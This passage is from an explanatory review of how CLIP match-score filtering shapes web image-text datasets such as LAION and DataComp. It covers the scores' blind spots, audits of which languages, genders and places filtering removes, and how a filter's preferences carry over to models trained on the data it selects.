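The word "photo" occurs with ferries no more often than with anything else, so it adds nothing to the score. "Ferje" has the highest ratio because it never occurs without a ferry, though five examples may be too few for a model to learn this. The data contain no ratio for "lautta", but the model still returns a score based on whatever the word's letters have in common with words in its training data, so an accurate Finnish caption could easily score like a mismatch.

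Experiments disagree on whether common words raise or lower a caption's score, possibly because they do both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that descriptive phrases that are rarer in training captions tend to get higher scores, perhaps because they are more specific. According to *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024), accurate captions made of common words like "man" and "car" tend to score low. But *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports higher scores for more frequent words. These papers used different texts and tests, so they don't settle which effect is larger in a web pool.

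Some texts score higher than they should. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, noticed that a text containing the word "image" tends to match any picture, so its offset is too high. Very plain pictures also score too high, because many words fit them. Specific pairs, such as a photograph of sheep with a text about sheep, could score too low by comparison.

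Their remedy is to subtract a measure of how well the image matches other texts and the text matches other images:

$$s_{ii}-\frac{\tau}{2}\left[\log\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+\log\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}\right]$$

The sums use random pairs from the pool, and ten batches are enough. Together with a second rule that favours images like those in the tests, the correction raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.3 percentage points over the best earlier filter that used only OpenAI's CLIP. *TuringViT* (2026) describes a similar step in a current system, which scores each caption relative to other images and captions and adds a bonus for informative wording. Such corrections remove the advantage of vague texts but don't supply associations that the filter model never learned.

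### A correct caption for an unfamiliar object

*MV-RAG* (2025), a paper on generating pictures of objects from several angles, tests CLIP on rare objects. CLIP gave clearly different scores to the specific name and the general category when the object was familiar, but almost the same score to both when it was rare. In three examples, it scored a wrong picture from an image generator above a real picture of the object. A caption that gives the exact name of an unusual tool or animal may therefore score no higher than one that gives only its category.

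CLIP can learn from surprisingly few examples. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) describes a CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned photographs. A search of the captions found fewer than ten mentions each for 29 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the model recognised 12 of those 29 at least half the time. Its accuracy was 48% and 20% on two classes for which the search found no mentions, though the search may have missed some.

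These results are less reassuring for filtering than for classification. A model classifies a picture correctly if it scores the right name above 999 others, but that name can still score below a filter's fixed cut-off of 0.28. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. The examples in *MV-RAG* were hand-picked failures, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

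### Words that appear in the picture

CLIP easily matches a book cover to alt text that gives the title, because it can recognize the words on the cover. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of them. In a third of all pairs, the image and the caption shared at least one word. Typical examples were posters, advertisements, book covers and presentation slides, and such pairs dominated the top 5% by match score.

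To find out how much the writing in the images contributed, the researchers painted over it and scored the pairs again with ViT-B/32. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, they painted over the areas where other, randomly chosen images had their writing, and the average fell only to 0.326, so most of the first drop came from losing the words. The two results differ by about 0.03, which is more than the gap between LAION's two cut-offs. If the ferry's name were painted in large letters on its hull, the caption "The *Marit* on her last crossing before the bridge opened" might pass a filter that it would otherwise fail.

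While competing in DataComp, ByteDance researchers exposed the effect by mirroring each image before scoring it (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2023, *The Devil is in the Details*). Mirroring leaves a dog recognizable but makes writing hard for CLIP to read, because OpenAI hadn't trained it on flipped images. Some pairs with extremely high scores then scored far lower, including an advertisement for a five-year service warranty that fell from 0.466 to 0.151. When the researchers kept 40% of the pool or less, filtering by the mirrored score also gave better models than filtering by the ordinary score.

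The training experiments by Lin and colleagues are the clearest evidence that a higher match score can mean worse data. They assembled sets of 3 million pairs according to how far the score fell when they painted over the writing in the images. The set with the smallest drop had an average score of 0.319, and a model trained on it reached 18.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The set with the largest drop had an average score of 0.376, and a model trained on it reached 0.9%. No dataset builder would use sets this extreme, but they show that the score can rise as the data become almost useless for recognising objects.

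Data like these are useful for some tasks. In a separate test with BLIP, another image-text model, training on images with writing raised accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered it on general questions about pictures from 71.1% to 68.9%. Someone building a model to read street signs would want such pairs, but the match score doesn't distinguish between a pair that teaches reading and one that teaches what a ferry looks like.

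### Numbers and word order

CLIP is poor at checking the numbers in product names. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Devil in the Number*, used it to score one picture of a Samsung S20 phone against three texts. The text that called the phone an S30 scored highest, followed by the one that correctly called it an S20. A text with no number, which was also correct, scored lowest.

That is one example, and the effect on filtering looks small. The researchers deleted numbers and bracketed text from the captions before scoring them, then trained on DataComp's smallest pool. ImageNet accuracy fell from 5.0% to 4.8% when they kept the top 30% of pairs and rose from 4.5% to 4.6% when they kept the top 40%. Differences this small could easily be chance. The share of kept texts containing a number also changed little, falling from 48.6% to 45.1% when they kept the top 30%.

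Yu and colleagues noticed that models trained on filtered data read digits poorly, and suspected that the match score was removing pictures with digits in them. They used another model to find 1.6 million such pictures in the unfiltered pool and added them to their selection. Accuracy on two digit-reading tests rose from 12.2% to 30.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by about one point. This doesn't prove that the filter caused a shortage of digit pictures, since adding relevant examples would probably have helped anyway.

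CLIP's score also depends little on how the words in a text fit together. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man" get almost the same score. This hardly matters for ferry tickets, but it matters more for texts about people, where the main information can be who is doing what to whom. A caption that reverses the roles could pass the filter as easily as a correct one.

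### Good descriptions that don't score higher

Researchers first proposed the match score as a way to grade machine-written captions without human examples. *CLIPScore* (2021) tested it on 250 of the authors' own photographs, which had never been online, so CLIP can't have memorised them. Two systems captioned each photograph, and the caption that most people preferred got the higher score in 86% of cases. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched people's preference in 72% of cases, so the score does reflect something that people care about.

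In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) placed each of 18 images in three different Wikipedia articles and asked sighted people to describe it for someone who couldn't see it. Then 16 blind and low-vision people, who need such descriptions, and 59 sighted people rated 68 of the descriptions in the context of their articles. The raters judged how good each description was overall, how well they could imagine the picture from it, and whether its details were relevant.

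The score did well on the easier test, separating true descriptions from mismatched ones. On the study's scale, which is more stretched than the filters', true descriptions averaged 0.73, and the same descriptions shuffled among the images averaged 0.43. But among the true descriptions, the score was almost unrelated to quality. Its correlation with the blind participants' overall ratings was 0.075, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For sighted participants who could see the image, it was 0.139. With only 68 descriptions, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but it is very unlikely to have missed a strong one.

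Length is one reason for the mismatch. Blind participants tended to prefer longer descriptions, but these didn't get higher match scores, and a very long one would exceed CLIP's 77-token limit. Another reason is context. One image showed a park with a sculpture in front of a gazebo. A description of the gazebo's six sides and domed roof is helpful in the article on gazebos but nearly useless in the article on sculpture. A filter gives the image and description the same score in both cases because the article isn't part of its input.

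When Kreiss and colleagues changed the score to take account of the article's text, its correlation with the blind participants' overall ratings rose to 0.201. That is still weak, but the formula was very simple. Newer models haven't solved the problem. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) finds that model-based judges don't consistently agree with blind and low-vision users' preferences, and *CANVAS* (2026) still describes automatic measures as capturing those preferences only weakly.

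The score doesn't separate descriptions from captions either. Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on Concadia, a collection of 96,918 images that each have both, in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*. CLIP gave the description the higher score in 49.4% of cases, about what chance would produce. One photograph had a description of Jimi Hendrix playing an electric guitar and a caption that gave only the name, place and date. The guitarist's name raised the match score, as expected if CLIP's training data often paired that name with his face. An unknown guitarist's name would presumably raise it much less.

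After further training on Concadia, CLIP preferred the description in up to about 90% of cases, and its correlation with blind participants' overall ratings rose from 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.29. The gentler of two training methods reduced its performance on ImageNet by around 10%, and the other reduced it much more. A dataset builder who judges filters by ImageNet accuracy would have little reason to accept that loss.

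A filter may not need to identify the best alt text for a blind reader, since its job is to remove mismatches. The match score works well for removing a mismatch like the file name under the ferry photograph. But a builder who keeps only the top 30% or 10% of a pool is probably also choosing among texts that fit their images, and the score is a poor measure of how well those texts describe the images. It responds to other things, such as printed words and names that appeared in the filter model's training data.

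Gadre and colleagues used ViT-B/32 to score several collections of captioned images. Stock photographs from Shutterstock averaged 0.314, and a set of 15 million Flickr photographs averaged 0.262, so a typical Flickr pair would fail LAION-2B's cut-off. But when the researchers trained models on 5 million pairs from each collection, the Flickr models had slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, 22.6% against 21.0%. The Shutterstock models did better when the researchers included harder versions of the ImageNet test in the average.

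A more accurate model also doesn't necessarily make a better filter. Yu and colleagues replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a much larger model that was better at recognising images, and used it to select the same number of pairs. The model trained on those pairs had an ImageNet accuracy of 29.5%, compared with 31.7% when OpenAI's CLIP selected the pairs, and they couldn't explain the difference.

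## Who and what the filter removes

A filter model scores a pair higher when it resembles the model's training data, so pairs about people, languages and places that are rare in that data could fail the filter more often. Testing this third claim requires both the unfiltered pool and the filtered set, but most dataset builders release only the pairs that passed. Gadre and colleagues released their pool, and Hong and colleagues used it to count what filtering by match score removes.

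### How the audit sorted the pool

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's rule (CLIP ViT-L/14 with a cut-off of 0.243) to the smallest version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs. The filter kept 3.84 million of them, or 30%. A group's share of the data therefore grows if more than 30% of its pairs pass and shrinks if fewer do.

CommonPool does not record who appears in a picture, so the researchers had to infer groups from the words and language of the text, the faces in the image, and the web address. Each method produces errors. Face software assigns gender from appearance and has only two categories, and a text containing the word "Christian" may be about a Christian Dior handbag.

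### Words that name a group of people

To analyze the text, Hong and colleagues reused 22 search patterns from an earlier study of text-only training data. The patterns cover gender, sexuality, race and religion, but not disability. They excluded "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes. Pass rates for the other words ranged from about 30% to about 70%, and were lowest for "gay", "Christian", "Latinx", "transgender", "lesbian" and "homosexual". Texts with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time.

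Texts with these words passed at a rate of 0.3, the average for the whole pool. But most of them are presumably in English, and English texts passed at a rate of 0.48. A pair whose text mentions a lesbian is therefore more likely to be dropped than an English pair picked at random.

The earlier study had found the same pattern in a filter that removes web pages containing blocklisted words. That is less surprising, because such lists target sexual and offensive language, while CLIP was not trained to detect either. Pornography may still partly explain the CLIP filter's pattern, since pornographic sites use words like "lesbian" and "Latina" as search tags, and a string of tags describes a picture poorly.

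Pass rates also changed when a text named both a gender and an ethnic group:

| Group named in the text | With a word for women | With a word for men |
|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Asian | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| European | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Hong and colleagues link the first two rows to the way American media have sexualised Latina and Asian women. That is plausible, but a pass rate doesn't show what the pictures contain. Some of the combinations are also rare. Texts that mention both "Asian" and "Christian" had a pass rate of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for "European" and "Christian", but the researchers included any combination that occurred at least ten times, so the lower figure may be based on very few pairs.

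They then took the common words in texts that mention men or women, and compared how often each word passed the filter alongside a word for women and alongside a word for men. "Queen", "Asian", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often with words for women. "Technology", "career", "person", "Texas", "tall", "comfortable" and "mature" passed more often with words for men. The differences in pass rate were between 0.1 and 0.2.

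Hong and colleagues conclude that the filter favors pairs that fit a stereotype. "Technology" and "career" fit this conclusion, while "tall" and "comfortable" could easily come from clothes listings. Chance may also have produced some of the gaps. The researchers included words that occurred in as few as 100 texts, and if half of those mentioned each gender, a gap of 0.1 or more would appear about a third of the time even with no real difference. They also showed only the 20 largest gaps in each direction. Chance would affect the more frequent words much less, so the list is better evidence of a general tendency than of a bias in any particular word.

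### Faces and exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition software on 100,000 of the images. It detected faces in about 18,000, and they used the roughly 11,000 that had exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for male faces than for female faces.

These figures are enough to recover both pass rates. Filtering multiplies the ratio of male to female faces by the ratio of their pass rates, $p_m$ and $p_f$:

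$$1.421\times\frac{p_m}{p_f}=1.639,\qquad p_m-p_f=0.038$$

The first equation gives $p_m/p_f = 1.153$. Putting this into the second gives $p_f = 0.248$ and $p_m = 0.286$. For a sample of exactly 11,000 faces, the numbers would be:

| | Male faces | Female faces | Male faces per 100 female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 6,456 | 4,544 | 142 |
| Pass rate | 0.286 | 0.248 | |
| After filtering | 1,845 | 1,125 | 164 |

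Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the group that was already scarcer also passed the filter less often. The difference is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The change sounds larger when described as a rise from 42% to 64% more men than women than when described as a fall in the female share of faces from 41% to 38%, though the two are equivalent.

The gap in pass rates is wider than average among faces aged 40 to 69. Rekognition also estimates age, and the researchers report these pass rates for the youngest and older groups:

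| Estimated age | Female faces | Pass rate | Male faces | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 203 | 0.28 | 105 | 0.23 |
| 10–19 | 624 | 0.24 | 379 | 0.23 |
| 40–49 | 348 | 0.20 | 799 | 0.28 |
| 50–59 | 243 | 0.24 | 737 | 0.28 |
| 60–69 | 54 | 0.22 | 290 | 0.28 |

In every row, the gender with fewer faces has the lower pass rate, as exclusion amplification predicts, but the evidence is much stronger for older women than for boys. Among people aged 40 to 69, the pass rate was about 0.22 for the 645 women and 0.28 for the 1,826 men, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The overall gap between girls and boys is about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

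As a check on Rekognition, the researchers also grouped the faces by comparing each one's CLIP embedding with those of portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race. This method shows which portraits CLIP treats as similar to a face, not the person's identity. The filter passed 608 of the 2,444 faces labelled female (25%) and 847 of the 3,070 labelled male (28%), a gap in the same direction as the one found with Rekognition.

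The results for race don't fit exclusion amplification. The method labelled 66.8% of the faces White, so these would have passed most often if the filter simply favoured the most common groups in the pool, but they had the second-lowest pass rate. Faces labelled Black passed most often, at a rate of 0.35 for men and 0.29 for women, followed by faces labelled Latino. Faces labelled Asian passed least often.

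The low pass rate for Asian faces also seems to contradict the keyword results, where English captions about Asian women did well. The language of the captions could explain both results. Many pictures of Asian people probably come with Chinese, Japanese or Korean captions, which CLIP scores poorly whatever the picture shows, while the word "Asian" appears mainly in English captions.

### Languages and places

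Language made a larger difference than gender. Hong and colleagues ran language-detection software on 100,000 texts and found that 35.5% were in English. The filter kept 48% of English texts and 30% of the whole pool, so it must have kept only about 20% of the texts in other languages. English therefore rose from 35.5% of the pool to about 57% of the filtered set.

Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, possibly because they share many words with English. Among the languages with at least 1,000 texts in the sample, rarer ones tended to have lower pass rates. Some of these differences may be an artefact of the language-detection software, which has to assign every text to a language, even file names and product codes. But CLIP learned mostly from English captions, so a large gap between English and other languages is not surprising.

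The pattern for countries was similar. Among web domains with at least 10,000 of the 12.8 million pairs, those with the highest pass rates were mostly Western and those with the lowest were mostly non-Western. When the researchers located websites by IP address, they also found that filtering increased the Western share. The filter also kept several kinds of copyrighted material at high rates, including pictures from stock-photo and news sites. Stock agencies' captions tend to name what is visible because that helps buyers find the pictures.

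Later audits cover many more pairs but start from filtered sets. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly 200 million people, all in pairs that had already passed the filter. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used a language model to identify the country a caption refers to. They studied English captions about 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in the cleaned LAION set, DataComp-1B and the older CC12M. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures matched to a country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated at 0.82 with the size of its economy.

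Most of that skew seems to come from the English-language web itself, before any filtering. Google researchers built CC12M without CLIP, and 12 of the 15 most common countries are the same in all three sets, so the match score can't be the main cause.

Filtering by language can still remove pictures of particular places. Basu and colleagues found that South America accounted for 26.4% of the Spanish-captioned pictures with an identified location in the cleaned LAION set, about fifteen times its share among the English-captioned ones. A filter that discards most Spanish captions will therefore discard many pictures of Peru and Argentina, even if it scores the images fairly.

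### Whether alt-text habits explain the gaps

Pass rates can differ even if the filter is fair. If shops in one country leave file names in the alt attribute and shops in another write full sentences, any useful filter will keep more image-text pairs from the second. Alt-text habits vary this much, as the repeated alt texts in some Wikipedia editions show, and they could also vary between groups of people.

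Hong and colleagues acknowledge that websites about one group may have better alt-text practices than websites about another, and that nobody can feasibly check this across CommonPool. But they argue that the gaps matter whatever their cause, because the filter determines who is in the data that developers go on to use.

This answer is good for someone who wants to know what a dataset contains, but less helpful for a developer deciding what to change. If the missing pairs had useless texts, another filter model would drop them too, and the developer should write new captions. If the texts were fine and CLIP misjudged them, another filter model would recover them.

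The researchers could partly separate the two explanations for countries by repeating the comparison with only English texts, which they did in an appendix. The gaps between Western and non-Western countries shrank, and some disappeared, so language accounts for much of the difference between countries. The filter may still be at fault, since a careful Korean caption can fail simply because CLIP learned from English ones. The gaps that remain among English texts could come from alt-text habits or from CLIP's unfamiliarity with the places.

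The results for gender and age have no such comparison. Older men pictured on the web may more often be politicians or executives whose photos are captioned with their names, and a famous name can raise the match score. If so, the gap would reflect who gets written about online as well as which people CLIP recognises.

A more direct test keeps the picture the same and changes only the text, so that differences in how people write alt text can't affect the result. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tried this with a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP scored "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" at 0.28, below LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3. A text calling her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. With Barack Obama's official portrait, a factual text scored below the cut-off and a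 false claim about his birthplace scored above it.

These examples show that a false and insulting text can score higher than a true one. They are weaker evidence of sexism in the score, because the second text about Collins also mentions her visible smile and orange suit. Changing only "astronaut" to "housewife" would have been a fairer test. To test for bias across whole groups, researchers would need to have people describe comparable pictures of each group to the same standard, then compare the scores. Without that comparison, the audit shows that the filter changes the mix of people in the data, but not how much of the change is due to CLIP's error.

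### A filter that ignores the text

LAION's aesthetic predictor scores only the picture, so alt-text habits can't affect its scores. It too relies on CLIP, but it favours different groups. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compares about 1.2 billion pictures that the predictor rated 4.5 or higher with the roughly 625,000 that it rated 6.5 or higher. Captions in the higher-rated set mentioned women proportionally more often than those in the larger set, and mentioned men and LGBTQ+ people less often. Of the higher-rated set's captions, 15,706 contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay", 20 "lesbian", 9 "transgender" and none "non-binary".

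On gender, this is the reverse of what Hong and colleagues found for faces. A developer who applied both filters, as Stable Diffusion's did, would first lose a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and women would then regain some of their share, though probably with different women in the pictures. A larger share isn't necessarily fairer treatment. Taylor and colleagues interpret the result as a male gaze, meaning that the predictor favours women as something to look at. They trace its preferences to its training data, scores from an English-language photography contest and from small groups of AI enthusiasts. LAION's founder decided how to combine the scores largely by personal taste.

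Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. The researchers interpret this as a preference for Western taste, but the predictor also seems to give low scores to photographs of objects, even Western ones. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of all 19 departments, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5. Comparing only paintings would better show how much the scores depend on culture.

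### What the filter should have removed

Besides wrongly dropping some pairs, filters keep others that no developer would want. The match score doesn't screen these out, because a pornographic picture with an accurate caption is a good match. CommonPool's builders used a separate filter for sexual content, but Hong and colleagues found explicit pictures that had passed both that filter and the match-score cut-off.

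LAION-400M had the same problem on its release in 2021. When Birhane and colleagues typed ordinary words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and the Spanish word for grandmother into its public search page, they got pornographic images, some depicting rape. The search page also ran on CLIP, so the results might have reflected the search method more than the dataset. The researchers therefore counted sexual terms in the dataset itself. Of 37,769 pairs that mentioned "Latina", 28% had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the text or the web address. For "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, the share was 34% of 34,516 pairs. These percentages may be too high, because some of the terms, such as "hot" and "adult", have innocent uses, and a search that matched parts of words would find "hot" in "photo".

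LAION's own labels were also unreliable. Of the 10,658 "Latina" pairs with such a term, CLIP had marked only 918 as unsafe. In other cases the picture was harmless, but the text combined a correct description with obscene tags. Such a pair can pass the match-score filter because part of its text fits the picture, and the picture contains nothing for an image-only detector to flag.

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much hateful text was left in LAION's datasets. Hate-speech software flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million texts from LAION-400M and 0.344% of 12.8 million from LAION-2B. The rate was 15% higher in LAION-2B, or about 12% by the paper's cautious estimate, which allows for sampling error. At 0.344%, the whole of LAION-2B would contain roughly 8 million image-text pairs with flagged text.

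Birhane and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the increase. LAION-2B had the lower match-score cut-off, and its builders may have drawn on worse parts of the web to get more pairs. The comparison can't separate the two, so it doesn't show that a stricter cut-off would reduce hateful text. Removing the pictures that LAION's detector rated unsafe helped only partly, as about 0.24% of the remaining texts were still probably hateful. The hate-speech software also makes mistakes, and it gave a high score to a political headline about immigrants and taxes. But its mistakes could explain the increase only if they differed between the two sets.

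Filters for text-only training data can also remove too much text while missing much of what is harmful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports a test of several filters, including a classifier that keeps documents resembling a collection of supposedly good web pages. That classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that other filters had identified as harmful, so harmful sentences were more likely than average to be kept. Mentions of women fell the most under every rule-based and classifier-based filter tested.

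Private information also got through CommonPool's cleaning. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found credit card and passport numbers in the pool and estimated that it contains at least 136,000 images of résumés. They also estimated that the face-blurring software its builders supplied missed at least 100 million faces.

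## How a filter's preferences reach the next model

Hong and colleagues compared a pool with the subset the filter kept, but didn't train models on either. A model trained on data with fewer women or fewer Korean captions might handle them worse. The reduction might also make little difference, since CLIP can learn some things from very few examples. Testing the fourth claim, that the selection changes the successor model, therefore requires comparing trained models.

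### What counts as inheritance

A trait is anything measurable about a model, such as its ImageNet accuracy or how often it mistakes a Norwegian ferry for a cargo ship. Let $T(F)$ be the trait's value in a model trained on the pairs that filter $F$ keeps from a pool, and $T(G)$ its value after identical training on what filter $G$ keeps from the same pool. Inheritance from $F$, measured against $G$, is the difference:

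$$I = T(F)-T(G)$$

$G$ can be another filter, a random selection or no filter, so inheritance is always relative to an alternative. Each value should be an average over several training runs, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary by chance.

Suppose a successor model recognises Norwegian ferries 40% of the time. If a model trained on the unfiltered pool recognises them 60% of the time, the filter lowered the rate by 20 percentage points. If that model also scores 40%, something other than the filter caused the weakness.

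A later model's social biases may come from the web itself rather than from the filter. Girrbach and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report near-universal agreement that CLIP learns social biases from stereotypes in its web-scraped training data. A successor trained on similar data would probably learn many of the same stereotypes without any filter.

A filter's preferences can also reach the next model through reused weights. Many developers build CLIP's encoders into a larger model, which then contains what CLIP learned, whatever data they add. Even this direct route doesn't reliably pass on CLIP's preferences. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes models for several tasks built on a range of CLIP models. When a CLIP model did better on one demographic group than another, the larger model built on it didn't necessarily show the same gap. When researchers connected CLIP models to frozen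 language models, the resulting representations converged regardless of which CLIP model they had started from.

Distillation is a third route, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. For the ferry photograph, a teacher might give "Red ferry leaving the harbour at dusk" a probability of 0.9, "Cargo ship at sea" 0.08 and "book now" 0.02, and the student would learn to match all three numbers. A filter passes on much less information because it only decides whether to keep or drop each pair, and the next model learns from the original captions.

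An experiment can isolate inheritance by applying several filters to one pool and training every successor the same way. The filters should differ in one known respect, such as whether their own training data included pictures from the past two years. They should also keep equal numbers of pairs, and training a successor on a random selection of that size would show how much of any effect comes from having fewer pairs. Researchers then measure the trait being studied in each filter and each successor. Most of the useful evidence comes from DataComp because it already fixes the pool and the training recipe.

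### What pass rates do to the odds

Suppose a pool has $n_A$ pairs from group A and $n_B$ from group B, and the filter passes them at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$. The odds between the groups after filtering are

$$\frac{n_A\,p_A}{n_B\,p_B}=\frac{n_A}{n_B}\times\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

Filtering multiplies the ratio of one group to another in the data by the ratio of their pass rates. The ratio of pass rates was 1.15 for male and female faces in the audit by Hong and colleagues. It was about 2.4 for English and all other languages, which had pass rates of 48% and about 20%.

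Pass rates of 60% and 50% shift the odds as much as pass rates of 6% and 5%, because the ratio is 1.2 in both cases. But stricter filters tend to produce larger ratios, so a small difference in average score matters more when a builder keeps only a small share of the pool. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that keeps 30% of group A keeps about 23% of group B, a ratio of 1.28. A cut-off that keeps 10% of group A keeps about 7% of group B, a ratio of 1.44.

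### When the shift compounds

Running the same filter twice over the same pairs has the same effect as running it once. Each pair gets the same score, so every pair that passed the first time passes again, and the ratio of pass rates in the second run is 1. Raising the cut-off for the second run removes more pairs, but leaves the same set as a single run at the higher cut-off.

Applying an old filter to a fresh pool also shifts the odds in that pool only once. LAION and DataComp did roughly this when each filtered new web data with OpenAI's CLIP. Their datasets may share a skew, but DataComp's isn't more skewed just because it came later.

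The skew can grow when a new filter learns from the filtered data. Its training set has fewer pairs from group B, so it may score that group lower than the old filter did and drop more of it from the next pool. Suppose the ratio of pass rates is $x^a$, where $x$ is the odds between the groups in the filter's training data and $a$ measures how strongly the filter's pass rates depend on those odds. If every fresh pool has odds $o$, the odds in successive filtered sets are

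$$x_{k+1}=o\,x_k^{\,a}$$

For $a$ between 0 and 1, the odds settle at $o^{1/(1-a)}$. If $a$ is 1 or more and group A is larger, the odds generally keep rising. The table starts with two pairs from group A for each pair from group B, and a first filter whose pass rates have a ratio of 1.2. All the numbers are invented.

| Odds of A to B | Same filter, fresh pools | New filter each time, $a=0.5$ | New filter each time, $a=1$ |
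|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First filtered set | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Third | 2.4 | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| Fourth | 2.4 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| In the long run | 2.4 | 4.0 | no limit |

The real value of $a$ probably differs between groups. The match score estimates how strongly a text and an image go together, not how common they are, so a group could lose half its pairs and still score well if enough remained for the filter to learn from. For such a group, $a$ would be close to 0. But $a$ could rise sharply once a language or an object became too rare for the filter to learn, as with the Finnish word for ferry.

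The odds can also grow if developers apply a new filter to an already filtered set instead of a fresh pool. The ratios then multiply, so three filters that each have a ratio of 1.2 among the pairs they receive shift the odds by a factor of 1.73.

### Filters tested on the same pool

The most thorough comparison of filters so far, *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023), concerns accuracy. It varies the filter while using DataComp's pools and training recipes. Fang and colleagues call any neural network that filters data a data filtering network (DFN) and judge it by the model trained on the data it selects.

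One experiment tested whether a more accurate CLIP model makes a better filter. CLIP models trained on different data and for different lengths of time each filtered the same pool of 128 million pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy didn't correlate with their successors'. One filter had 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP but led to an equally good successor. Yu and colleagues found the same with their much larger filter model. A successor therefore doesn't simply inherit its filter's overall accuracy.

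The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a fairly clean set of web captions, and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. They trained a filter on each mixture and applied it to the same pool. As the unfiltered share grew, the filters' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but the accuracy of models trained on the data they selected dropped as soon as the mixture contained a small share of unfiltered pairs. With that share or more, filtering was only slightly better than not filtering.

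This is inheritance in the sense defined above, since the pool and the training stayed the same and only the filter's education changed. It is also a surprising result, because there are theoretical reasons to expect a filter trained on messy data to help. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, analysed a simplified version of CLIP in which a fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ pairs match and the rest combine an image with a random other image's text. Half the data trains a filter, the filter selects from the other half, and a new model trains on the selection. Leaving out constants, the errors are

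$$\text{without filtering: }\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{with filtering: at most }\frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta n}}$$

If a quarter of the pairs match, the error is $4/\sqrt{n}$ without filtering and $2/\sqrt{n}$ with it, so a model trained without filtering would need four times as many pairs to do as well. When very few pairs match, the filtered error stops depending on the matching fraction $\eta$, because some random mismatches happen to fit and are useful for training.

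The assumption of random mismatches may explain the disagreement. Bad alt text on the web has patterns, and phrases like "book online, best price" turn up with particular kinds of pictures. A filter trained on such pairs would learn those patterns as genuine associations and select more pairs that fit them. Pareek and colleagues also warn that filtering can worsen bias by selecting some subpopulations more than others, though their mathematical model doesn't include subpopulations.

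Fang and colleagues also compared different kinds of filter on the pool of 128 million pairs. Some were classifiers that use only the image to estimate whether it resembles a chosen set of good examples. Another used M3AE, a model that learns by filling in missing parts of images and texts.

| Filter | Its training data or good examples | Successor's ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
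| None | | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Image classifier (ResNet-34) | Conceptual 12M | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Image classifier (ResNet-34) | ImageNet | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Image classifier (on CLIP embeddings) | Conceptual 12M | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| Image classifier (on CLIP embeddings) | ImageNet | 26.6% | 29.5% |
| M3AE | Conceptual 12M | 23.7% | 29.7% |
| CLIP | Conceptual 12M | 28.9% | 33.5% |

CLIP was the best filter, but the classifiers show more clearly how a successor inherits a filter's preferences. Switching the classifiers' examples of good data from Conceptual 12M to ImageNet raised the successor's ImageNet accuracy by 3.9 points with one kind of classifier and 4.8 with the other. The successors improved without training on ImageNet's pictures because the filter chose web pictures that resembled them.

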